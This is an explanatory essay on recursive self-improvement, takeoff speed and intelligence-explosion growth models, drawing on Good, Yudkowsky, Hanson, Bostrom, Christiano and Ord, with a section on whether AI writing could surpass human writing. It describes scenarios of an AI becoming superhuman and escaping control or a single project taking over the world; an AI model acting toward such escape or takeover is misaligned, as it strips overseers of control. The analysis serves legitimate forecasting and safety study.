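# Recursive self-improvement, fast takeoff and whether AI writing will surpass human writing

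## What do recursive self-improvement, fast takeoff and better AI writing mean?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more with the next ones. People may still take part. One possible result is a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond human ability too quickly for society to respond. Guesses at how long that would take range from days to about a year. The mathematician I. J. Good published the underlying argument in 1965. It remained a thought experiment for decades, until AI companies began handing much of their own programming to their models and it became a practical question. A takeoff might make AI better than humans at writing, among other abilities, though AI writing might also surpass human writing without one.

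### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It is a neural network, made of many layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections, called weights, determine what the network does. In pre-training, an algorithm sets the weights automatically as developers run a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, through the network. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. The resulting base model has learned many facts, styles and patterns. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading system built from scratch costs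 hundreds of millions of dollars.

A base model continues text but does not reliably do what a user wants, so developers train it further. One method is fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of texts, such as medical records or a single novelist's books. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training makes the rewarded kind more likely. The reward can come from people who mark the answers they prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Automatic checks work only for verifiable tasks, whose results can be checked easily and reliably. These include proofs and programs but not short stories. Developers also train models to reason through a problem in writing before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains increasingly to this later training and to extra computation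 at the time of use, and less to model size.

All of this takes compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training models, running experiments and running the finished product. Algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability, has improved quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to train a model to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate at threefold a year and cites other work that puts it at sixfold. It multiplies its threefold figure by the yearly growth in spending on chips (2.5-fold) and in calculation per dollar (1.5-fold) to get roughly a tenfold yearly rise in "effective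 compute", but stresses that all these factors are uncertain.

Efficiency matters most for a feedback loop. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that developers can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

Developers measure models' ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In SWE-bench, a model receives a real program and a real bug report, and it succeeds if its fix passes the project's own tests. Models' scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. High scores often overstate how useful a model is in practice, because real work is messier than a test. Most writing has no answer key, so researchers rely on blind comparisons, in which judges choose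 between texts without knowing who or what wrote them.

### Four ideas that often share one name

Cunningham and colleagues rightly complain that authors use "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes nearly every technology. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, applies it only to an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously (*When AI builds itself*, June 2026). In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord deliberately defines it broadly, to cover everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, even if the gains soon fade.

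The inclusive sense is more useful because it lets us ask how strong the loop is without first settling whether people have left it. It also fits how the work is done. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that can run through AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres together. It need not be a single program rewriting its own code. The loop is recursive because the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for improvement in the next. AI doing a larger share of the work is not enough to prove that this is happening.

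Four different situations hide under the term, and evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for another.

The mildest form of recursive self-improvement is AI helping with the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. This is already routine. By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, though people still chose most of the goals.

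Full automation means AI does all of that research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish it from "automatability", the point at which AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. A company might keep employing researchers after that point because the law requires it or habits change slowly.

Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of people and chips stayed fixed. This is hard to observe because neither has stayed fixed. Spending has risen sharply, and it may explain why progress speeds up. Full automation does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration either, because a laboratory with no human researchers could still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than AI's ability to find them.

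An intelligence explosion is Good's name for the runaway improvement that would follow once machines design better machines. Authors now disagree widely about how fast that improvement must be to count. Chan and colleagues mean an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of advances into months or less. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines it as AI building ever better AI, which produces exponential growth in capabilities. That is a weak requirement, since effective compute has already grown exponentially for a decade. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.

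Suppose that an AI system's ability doubles in twelve months, then again in six, then in three, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would fit into two years, so the system's ability would become infinite in a finite time. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to follow such a curve to its end. The serious claim is that the curve might fit well for a while, over a very large range of ability, before some limit takes over.

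Another distinction applies to all four. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capability, which is skill at improving algorithms and at similar verifiable tasks, from broad capability, which is skill across the work that people value. A self-improvement loop could quickly raise narrow capability and leave many other skills unchanged.

### Measures of takeoff speed

The usual terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises the book's question as how fast a human-level AI might become superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues intuitively define a superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. For Bostrom, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. People now use these terms more loosely. Chan and colleagues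 worry about an intelligence explosion over some months, which would be moderate on Bostrom's scale, though the difference would matter little to a legislature that needs two years to pass a law.

Bostrom times takeoff from the point when AI reaches the human level, which may not fall on any particular day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current systems "jagged" because they excel at very hard problems but fail at some basic tasks.

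In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that measures takeoff by economic growth rather than intelligence. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The word "slow" is misleading, because this would be faster than any global growth in recorded history. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while at 3% a year, closer to the recent norm, doubling takes more than two decades. The point of the test is whether the world would have some warning, in the form of a period of obvious upheaval before the most extreme one.

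There is little historical precedent for skipping that period. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* searched estimates of world output for any doubling that wasn't preceded by one taking four times as long. It found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC. One roughly coincides with the beginnings of agriculture, and the data for that era are too sparse to support strong conclusions.

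World output is also an imperfect measure of takeoff, because it may lag behind advances in AI. An AI system could become far superhuman, and escape control, before new factories and power stations show up in the statistics. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy therefore used a measure closer to the technology. It estimated the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. This period ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins, so two forecasters who both predict a three-year takeoff may mean different stages of AI development.

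By any of these measures, the speed of takeoff depends heavily on the generation time, which is the time from one AI system to the successor it helps build. Chan and colleagues note that training runs alone can now last three months or more. Unless training becomes much shorter, or developers find ways to keep improving a model without retraining it from scratch, a takeoff within days would require an enormous improvement within a single generation.

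### What would it mean for AI to write better than people?

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. He includes writing among those fields and lists the ability to "write extremely good novels" next to proving unsolved theorems. Testing whether a model meets this standard for writing would require several choices that people who discuss AI writing often leave open.

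"Better" writing can mean that ordinary readers prefer it, that experts such as editors or writing teachers judge it good, or that it is accurate and contains something new. Neither group's preference shows whether a text is accurate, and the two groups can disagree. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a blind comparison in which expert judges preferred human writing 82.7% of the time when the models had only instructions and examples to go on, while lay judges consistently preferred the AI's writing.

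Training rewards some of these more than others. Feedback from ordinary raters rewards what they like. Expert judgement is scarce and expensive, and experts disagree. A date or a quotation is easy to check against its source, but only somebody who knows a field well can tell whether an idea in it is new, and sometimes nobody can tell for years. If AI writing improves first where feedback is easiest to get, it should become popular before it becomes deep.

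"Human writing" is just as loose a term, since it covers both an office worker's email and *Middlemarch*. The standard could be the average adult, the professional writer, or the best writers, and each is much higher than the one before. The human writers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study had graduate training in creative writing and were imitating acclaimed authors. A model that beats them has met a professional standard at imitation but has not beaten the authors they imitated.

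It also matters how much of the text is the AI's own. A model may write unaided from a short instruction. A person may then edit the draft, cutting weak parts and correcting errors, so some of the judgement is human. Or the model may rewrite a person's text, in which case the facts, the argument and perhaps the structure came from that person. A reader's preference for the rewritten version shows that the model can polish prose, but only unaided text directly tests whether it can come up with something worth saying.

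"AI writes better than people" can mean simply that readers like an AI's rewrite of an average person's essay. It can also mean that a model, without help, writes books that experts judge to be true, original and better than the best that people have written. Evidence for the first claim gives little support to the second.

The claim also comes in two forms, which need different evidence. In one, better writing results from a takeoff, because recursive self-improvement produces far superhuman AI that writes better than anyone. This form risks being true by definition, since Good's "ultraintelligent machine" far surpasses people in all intellectual activities, including writing. It has content only if the takeoff could happen without better writing, for example as a runaway improvement in algorithms and other verifiable tasks. The question is then whether such narrow gains carry over to broad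 capability. Chan and colleagues allow that AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics long before it does so generally.

In the other form, AI writing passes human writing through ordinary progress, perhaps with no more than fine-tuning of existing models. This doesn't depend on a feedback loop taking off, and the evidence for it comes from comparing texts. Something like this may already have happened in a few narrow areas. On the social network X, volunteers attach short explanatory notes to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that a note from one AI writer had a 29% chance of earning a "helpful" rating, against 17% for notes by top human writers. Top human writers are a high standard, but the notes are only a few sentences long, and the AI and human writers seldom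 competed over the same post. Most of the AI notes that raters found helpful were on posts for which no person had proposed a note, and 41% of the posts that gained a helpful note had none from an AI.

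## Why would machines that design machines improve ever faster?

Good had the idea of an intelligence explosion some years before the 1965 paper that made it famous. "Once a machine is designed that is good enough", wrote Good (1959) in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, people can set it to designing an even better one, and an explosion "will clearly occur". The version that people still quote is a single paragraph of Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Set out in steps, including two that Good left unstated (4 and 5), the argument runs:

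1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Some of those machines would be better than the ultraintelligent machine itself.
5. Each new machine could repeat the trick, and the gains would not dwindle.
6. So machine intelligence would climb rapidly, far beyond where it began.

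The first three steps are hard to dispute, since the third follows from the other two. Step 4 is plausible. Human engineers will have built the first ultraintelligent machine, so a better engineer than any of them could presumably build a better one, though it might take years.

Step 5 is the weak one. Ord notes that Good assumes without argument that the design process can repeat. Suppose a machine scores 100 on a scale of ability and designs a machine that scores 110. That machine designs one that scores 115, the next scores 117.5, and the gains keep halving. Every machine in the series designs a better one, as Good expected, but none reaches 120.

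In *The Singularity*, which starts from Good's paragraph, the philosopher David Chalmers later named the missing premise the "proportionality thesis". It holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The machine at 110 would then design one at 120, and the steps would stop shrinking. Equal steps at equal intervals still produce only steady progress, so an explosion also requires the steps to grow or come faster.

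In 1965, Good rated it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. He also predicted that the first one would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which looks much more accurate because today's leading systems are neural networks. Neither result helps to settle step 5.

### Do returns on intelligence stay high?

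The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended step 5 at greater length than almost anyone. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he treats it as a question about investment, asking how much intelligence an AI system gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself.

To make the question precise, he borrows a number from nuclear physics. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. In 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago produced the first human-made chain reaction. It reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. The level rose that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown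 of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. For self-improvement, it therefore matters both how much each round of improvement yields and how long the round takes.

Yudkowsky describes three cases. If k is below 1, self-improvement dies out. Many computing problems require exponentially more computation for each equal gain, so an AI system that faced only such problems would gain less from each round. If k is slightly above 1, AI adds to exponential growth like that of the world economy. Yudkowsky expects the third case, in which k is well above 1 and the rounds are short.

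His main evidence is the human brain. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take evolution ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if each improvement were much harder than the last. Human brains grew to about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, not a hundred times. They also use about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had stopped being useful, evolution should have used more efficient wiring to shrink the brain and save energy, but over most of human evolution the brain grew instead. Natural selection got these results by blind trial and error and never became a better designer, as an AI system that improved its own design skills would.

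One objection is that humans may owe most of their advantage over chimpanzees to a threshold they crossed once, when they learned to accumulate knowledge. People could reach the Moon only because they had pooled knowledge through speech and writing over many generations. If so, the human advantage is a poor guide to what a further increase in intelligence would bring. Yudkowsky replies that humans may be barely over the threshold, since they can't copy a complete skill from one person to another as AI systems might. He may be right, but he was guessing about minds that nobody had built.

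The brain evidence counts against the most pessimistic view, that greater intelligence always requires exponentially more hardware. But it doesn't give a value of k for AI research. That value depends on how difficulty grows for engineers, which Yudkowsky accepts may differ from how it grows for evolution.

He also expected the gains to come mainly from better software, because an AI system could rewrite code without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Small gains that compound quickly can exceed a large gain that comes slowly. He compares an investment that returns 100-fold in a year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. Compounded hourly, the second returns more than 6,000-fold over the year.

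In the blog post *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky went further and argued that self-improvement should either peter out or race ahead. Progress at a pace comfortable for people would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely. A commenter objected that his equation for reinvested gains allows any growth rate, with no special boundary between fast and slow. That is true of the equation, but Yudkowsky's better point is that human timescales cover only a small part of the range of possible speeds. However, people build the early systems, run the experiments and supply the chips, which ties the process to human timescales at least at the start.

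Yudkowsky's views on hardware have aged badly. He once guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps one from 1996. Developers instead reached today's abilities by training models on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a review of predictions from the debate described below, dates this shift to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. AlexNet's most important feature was code that ran on graphics chips, which let its makers train a far bigger network than they otherwise could have.

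This doesn't rule out much better algorithms. The compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, which suggests that the earlier software wasted a lot of it. Yudkowsky seems to have been wrong about what the first capable systems would need, but he may still be right about what a later system could do with the same chips.

### Would one project race ahead?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated Yudkowsky on their shared blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for a sudden, huge increase in one AI system's ability, which Yudkowsky expected to take weeks or hours. Hanson's *Foom Debate, Again* describes the scenario as a cheap, unnoticed AI project in a basement becoming able to take over the world in perhaps a weekend. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of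 Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a fuller version, in which a small team finds one big innovation in software architecture and gets far ahead of everyone else.

Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool. It owns a set of tools useful for improving one another, keeps its main improvements to itself, and plans to emerge when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. He thought that tools had often improved one another in bursts, but that at most three such bursts in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

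Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand professionals. It had the right idea decades early, but it never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

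Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He pointed to "recursivity", how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own resources or design. A mouse may save an engineer time, but it doesn't change the engineer's brain. This distinction is fair, so Engelbart's failure is only modest evidence about a system that could improve the designer itself.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about speed than the word "foom" suggests. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises Hanson's view as a gradual revolution like those in agriculture and industry, but Hanson also predicted a world economy that doubles in between a month and a year. They disagreed more deeply about whether improvements would spread between AI projects. Knowledge crosses borders, so no country stays far ahead of all others for long, whereas humans raced ahead of chimpanzees because their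 genetic improvements could not spread to another species. Yudkowsky thought that AI projects would be more like species, with designs so different that one project could hardly use another's improvements. Hanson thought that the designs would converge, as those of cars and most other technologies had, which would make improvements easy to share.

Hanson's prediction was better. Most leading systems now use the transformer, a neural network design, and an improvement to it can help with text, speech and images alike. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* also credits Hanson on compute, because he expected progress when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. It credits Yudkowsky with dismissing Cyc, a database of hand-written facts that Hanson thought promising, and with expecting AI to arrive before computer simulations of scanned human brains. Overall, it puts Hanson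 slightly ahead. Some of its readers disagree about sharing, and note that developers mostly train new models from scratch and that averaging two language models usually fails unless they began from the same early training.

So far, progress has come from large firms with many chips rather than from a single program rewriting itself. Schlak (2026) reports in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* that no AI can yet make a complete, improved copy of itself. AI improves small parts of its own software, such as code that affects training speed, but people still choose which parts it works on.

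Hanson's picture does not fit perfectly either. He argued in *How Different AGI Software* that human-level AI would need a range of abilities closer to a nation's than a firm's. A single firm's model now has a very wide range, although it learned this from text written by millions of people. The industry is also less open than Hanson's community of toolmakers. Yudkowsky's conditions under which one project might get far ahead of the rest included a small number of leading projects that keep most of their research to themselves, which is close to the present situation. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence from an outside assessment of its research speed on the grounds that it might help other developers. Secret improvements could make it harder for rivals to keep up than it was when designs were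 shared.

### Effort divided by difficulty

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed that the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by how good that effort is. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes.

Suppose an AI system scores 100 on a measure of ability, and its developers put in 10 units of effort a month to improve it. If each extra point takes 5 units, the system gains 2 points a month. Now suppose the AI also contributes 1 unit a month for every 10 points it scores. At 100 it adds 10 units, so the total is 20 and the gain is 4 points a month. At 200 it adds 20 units, so the total is 30 and the gain is 6 points a month. Progress speeds up as the AI improves.

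This assumes that a point still takes 5 units of effort. If it now takes 15, the gain falls back to 2 points a month, the speed at which the developers began alone. If it takes 30, the gain is 1 point a month, and a system twice as capable as before improves at half the original speed. More effort from AI speeds up progress only if recalcitrance grows more slowly than the effort does.

Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which the system itself supplies most of the effort. In this example, it comes just after a score of 100. He thought an explosive takeoff was likely beyond the crossover, partly because recalcitrance might be low around the human level. Developers could buy more chips that already existed. An AI might also reach human level without having read very much, then improve a great deal quickly by reading the internet.

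The formula is true by definition, since it defines recalcitrance as effort divided by the progress that effort produces, but the reasons for expecting low recalcitrance can be wrong. Developers trained models on much of the internet while those models were still far below human ability, so a late jump in ability from reading it now looks unlikely. Firms have also been buying chips in huge numbers for years, which leaves less idle hardware for a newly capable system to use.

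### Would weaker versions come first?

Christiano, who proposed the test based on economic doublings, defended a slower takeoff in 2018 without relying on any estimate of recalcitrance. He argued that before anyone builds an AI system that is excellent at AI research, somebody will probably build one that is merely decent at it. A decent system would already be valuable, so firms have a strong reason to build it as soon as they can. By the time the excellent system arrives, weaker systems will already have sped up progress, and its advantage over them will be modest. Progress might be extremely fast by then, but it would have reached that speed without a sudden jump.

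The leap from chimpanzees to humans seems to be a counterexample. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky took it as light evidence that general intelligence has a threshold, where capability jumps once the last necessary part is in place. Christiano answered that evolution had been selecting chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for skill at science or technology, so the ability to build a civilisation appeared suddenly. AI developers, by contrast, look for useful abilities at every stage and try to sell even the clumsy early versions.

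Much of this has happened as Christiano expected. Models were bad at fixing real software bugs, then mediocre, then good, and companies used them long before they could replace an engineer. SWE-bench scores rose continuously and quickly over two years. His economic prediction is still untested, because world output has not yet doubled in four years, let alone in one.

Gradual improvement in AI may still lead to a sudden change. In Chicago, Fermi's team drew the last control rod out of the pile a few inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then settled. After a final pull of twelve inches, it kept rising, although the multiplication factor k had only gone from just below 1 to just above it. AI's help with its own development could pass a similar point after years in which the effect of each gain died out. People would by then have had long practice with weaker systems,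 as Christiano predicts, but they might still not know how close that point was. Fermi had calculated in advance which layer of uranium would bring the pile to that point, but Yudkowsky doubted that anyone understood intelligence well enough to do the same for AI.

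## When does the feedback loop speed itself up, and when does it fade?

Yudkowsky's multiplication factor and Bostrom's recalcitrance describe the same two opposing effects. Better AI brings more effort to AI research, but each further improvement takes more effort than the last. Economists have a simple equation that shows which effect dominates, given the strength of each, and, just as important, how long that takes.

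### Growth that feeds on itself

Let A be a measure of how good AI systems are, such as algorithmic efficiency, and suppose that the speed at which A rises depends only on A:

dA/dt = c × A^r

The left side is how fast A grows. On the right, c sets the overall pace, and the exponent r sets how strongly A feeds back into its own growth.

If r is exactly 1, a system with twice the A improves twice as fast. This is exponential growth, as in a savings account with a fixed interest rate, and every doubling takes the same time. If r is below 1, A keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. At r = 0 there is no feedback, and A rises in a straight line. If r is above 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, and the curve has a vertical asymptote at the end of that period.

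Each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the last. At r = 2, the factor is one half. At r = 0.5, it is 1.41, so if the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 17 months.

### When AI supplies the researchers

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a version of this equation for technology in general, and several recent models of AI research start from it:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

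Here L is the number of researchers and δ (delta) is their productivity. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.8, a team twice as large makes only 74% more progress, because some members work on the same ideas or hinder one another. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4, the same team's percentage rate of progress drops by 24% every time A doubles.

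With a fixed number of researchers, any β above zero makes growth fade. This fits evidence cited by Cunningham and colleagues that steady progress in other industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, has needed ever more research effort. Jones explained the long exponential rise of technology by arguing that technology had allowed the population to grow exponentially too, which kept the number of researchers growing.

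AI could replace that slow route with a fast one. Suppose AI systems do all the research, each about as well as a person, on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. L then equals compute times A, and putting that into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × compute^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Since δ and compute stay constant, this is the first equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ, because there are more AI researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and fades if λ is smaller.

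Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson state the same condition in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), but they use the ratio λ/β, which they call r. This ratio usually differs from the exponent. For example, when λ is 0.8 and β is 0.4, the exponent is 1.4 and r is 2. But both cross 1 at the same point, so either one shows whether progress accelerates.

The pace of the feedback loop depends heavily on the gap between λ and β. To illustrate, suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes eight months in each case, which is about the doubling time when efficiency triples every year.

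| λ | β | Exponent | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 76% as long | 31 months | Asymptote after about 33 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 93% as long | 60 months | Asymptote after about ten years |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 7% longer | 111 months | Growth fades but never stops |

With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.4, the doublings take 8 months, then 6.1, 4.6, 3.5 and so on. Ten doublings, which make a system about a thousand times as efficient, take 31 months. Under the formula, infinitely many more doublings would follow in the next two months.

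With 0.6 and 0.5, growth also has an asymptote, so it is mathematically just as explosive. But the second doubling still takes seven and a half months, and a thousandfold gain takes five years, compared with six years and eight months under plain exponential growth from the same start. For several years, people living through the faster growth would have trouble telling it from the exponential kind.

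With 0.5 and 0.6 the loop fades, and yet efficiency still rises a thousandfold in a little over nine years.

The three cases are hardest to tell apart at the beginning. After one year, efficiency has risen 3.1-fold in the most explosive case, 2.9-fold in the slower explosion and 2.8-fold in the case that fades. Published estimates of the current yearly rise range from about 2.5-fold to tenfold, partly because they measure different things, so a year of such data could not show which case the world was in.

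Progress also doesn't need to be explosive to be dangerous. Ord gives the example of AI that speeds up research tenfold and then leaves it at that pace. A decade of progress would arrive every year, even though the shape of the curve would not change.

The model leaves out an important possibility, that AI researchers could become cleverer. In the model, they only become cheaper to run, and therefore more numerous. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on raising their own intelligence whenever that was more productive. However, the model rests on the generous assumption that a growing number of AI researchers can work at full speed without extra chips for their experiments.

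### Faster than exponential, but with no asymptote

In the equation with A to the power r, all growth that is faster than exponential has an asymptote. Ord showed in August 2026 that this is a quirk of the equation. Suppose that A is the number of AI researchers, and that each one becomes slightly more productive as their number grows, in proportion to its logarithm, because they learn a little from one another. Then:

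dA/dt = A × log A

A now squares itself at equal intervals. If it starts at 10, it grows to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. It eventually overtakes any exponential, but it is still finite on every date.

A growth curve has a vertical asymptote only if the total time it takes to climb from its starting height to infinity is finite. That total is the sum of the times taken by all the small steps along the way. Each step takes a time equal to its height divided by the speed at that point. The total is finite when the speed is A^1.1 but infinite when it is A × log A, because then each squaring of A takes as long as the last and A can be squared without end.

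Only a narrow band of equations lies between exponential growth and an asymptote, and a small amount of duplicated effort could push a real process out of it. Ord concedes that, on its own, this band would be little more than a curiosity. But it becomes far wider once the equations include the time each cycle of the loop takes.

All the equations so far assume that an improvement helps with the next one instantly. In practice, someone or something must first design a change, test it, train a system that includes it and put that system to work. The howl of a microphone picking up its own speaker also builds up in steps. When the two are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, short enough for a smooth curve to describe the sound well enough. Steps in AI development may last months or years.

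If generation time, the length of one trip around the loop, cannot fall below some minimum above zero, then only a finite number of trips can happen before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount to A, so A cannot reach infinity by that date, however large the gains are. For example, if A grows in proportion to A squared, it reaches infinity in finite time under the smooth equation, but grows only doubly exponentially in fixed steps.

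An asymptote therefore requires generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the first generation takes twelve months and later ones take a half, a third, a quarter of that, and so on, the total time still grows without limit. A thousand generations take seven and a half years, and a million take more than fourteen. If the later generations instead take a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth of the first, and so on, infinitely many fit into 20 months.

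Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a model of this kind in 1985. Computer speeds were doubling about every two years. If AI took over making computers faster, each doubling in speed would also make the AI work twice as fast. Each doubling would then take half as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

When generation time shrinks fast enough, the size of each gain hardly matters. Adding a fixed amount each time is enough to reach an asymptote, and so is adding ever-smaller amounts, provided their sum grows without limit. But large gains can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. Ord describes a loop in which each generation multiplies A by 2 to the power of A, an enormous gain, yet it never reaches an asymptote because generation time shrinks only as a half, a third, a quarter and so on. This limits Good's argument,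 because machines that make ever bigger improvements to their successors can produce extremely fast growth, but not infinite growth in finite time unless the successors also arrive ever sooner.

Falling doubling times are weak evidence that growth will become infinite at a finite date. If monthly growth rises from 10% to 20% to 30% and keeps rising at that pace, the doubling time approaches zero and growth eventually outpaces every exponential, but it remains finite at every date.

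Ord has strong reasons for thinking it highly unlikely that generation time could fall to nearly nothing. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. But a better method of pre-training takes months to bring any benefit, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades. The fast loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so an unchanged model that kept redesigning its scaffold would probably soon run out of improvements. Eth and Davidson consider AI systems that repeatedly shorten their own training, but they do not suggest that this could go on indefinitely.

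In the most explosive case in the table, the fifth doubling should take 2.6 months, less than the three months that Chan and colleagues give for many training runs. Beyond that point, the formula assumes research help from models that haven't finished training, unless one generation brings much more than a doubling or most of the gains come from changes that need no new training run. A real process would therefore not reach the asymptote at 33 months, though it might stay close to the curve for the first two years.

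In Ord's alternative sketch, people do the research at first and A grows exponentially. As AI takes over more of the work, generation time falls towards machine speed and the growth rate climbs. If each generation still brings the same percentage gain once generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but much steeper than before, until A approaches some ceiling and levels off. In this scenario, the speed of a takeoff depends mainly on the minimum generation time and the gain per generation, and much less on whether the curve has an asymptote in theory.

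### How strong is the loop now?

The values of λ and β in the table are invented, and they apply to a world in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues worked out a condition in September 2026 that also covers the present mixture of people and machines. AI progress sustains its own acceleration, with the number of people and chips held fixed, if:

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

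Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one percent. The return to research measures how much extra research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency. In Jones's equation it is λ/β, which Eth and Davidson call r. If AI did all the research and greater efficiency only added more AI researchers, the other two factors would have a product of 1, leaving Eth and Davidson's condition.

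Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume efficiency triples each year. They assume research effort also triples, because staff numbers at leading developers have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. That gives a return of 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. One point is the gap between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Across past models, a tenfold increase in training compute came with a gain of about 15 points. If more efficient algorithms raise the score as much as the equivalent increase in compute, one more point requires an efficiency gain of about 15%.

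With a return of 1, one point of capability has to raise research effort by about 15% to produce another point. The extra effort eventually raises efficiency by 15%, which is worth one point. The gains grow with each trip around the loop if a point raises research effort by more than that, and shrink if it raises it by less.

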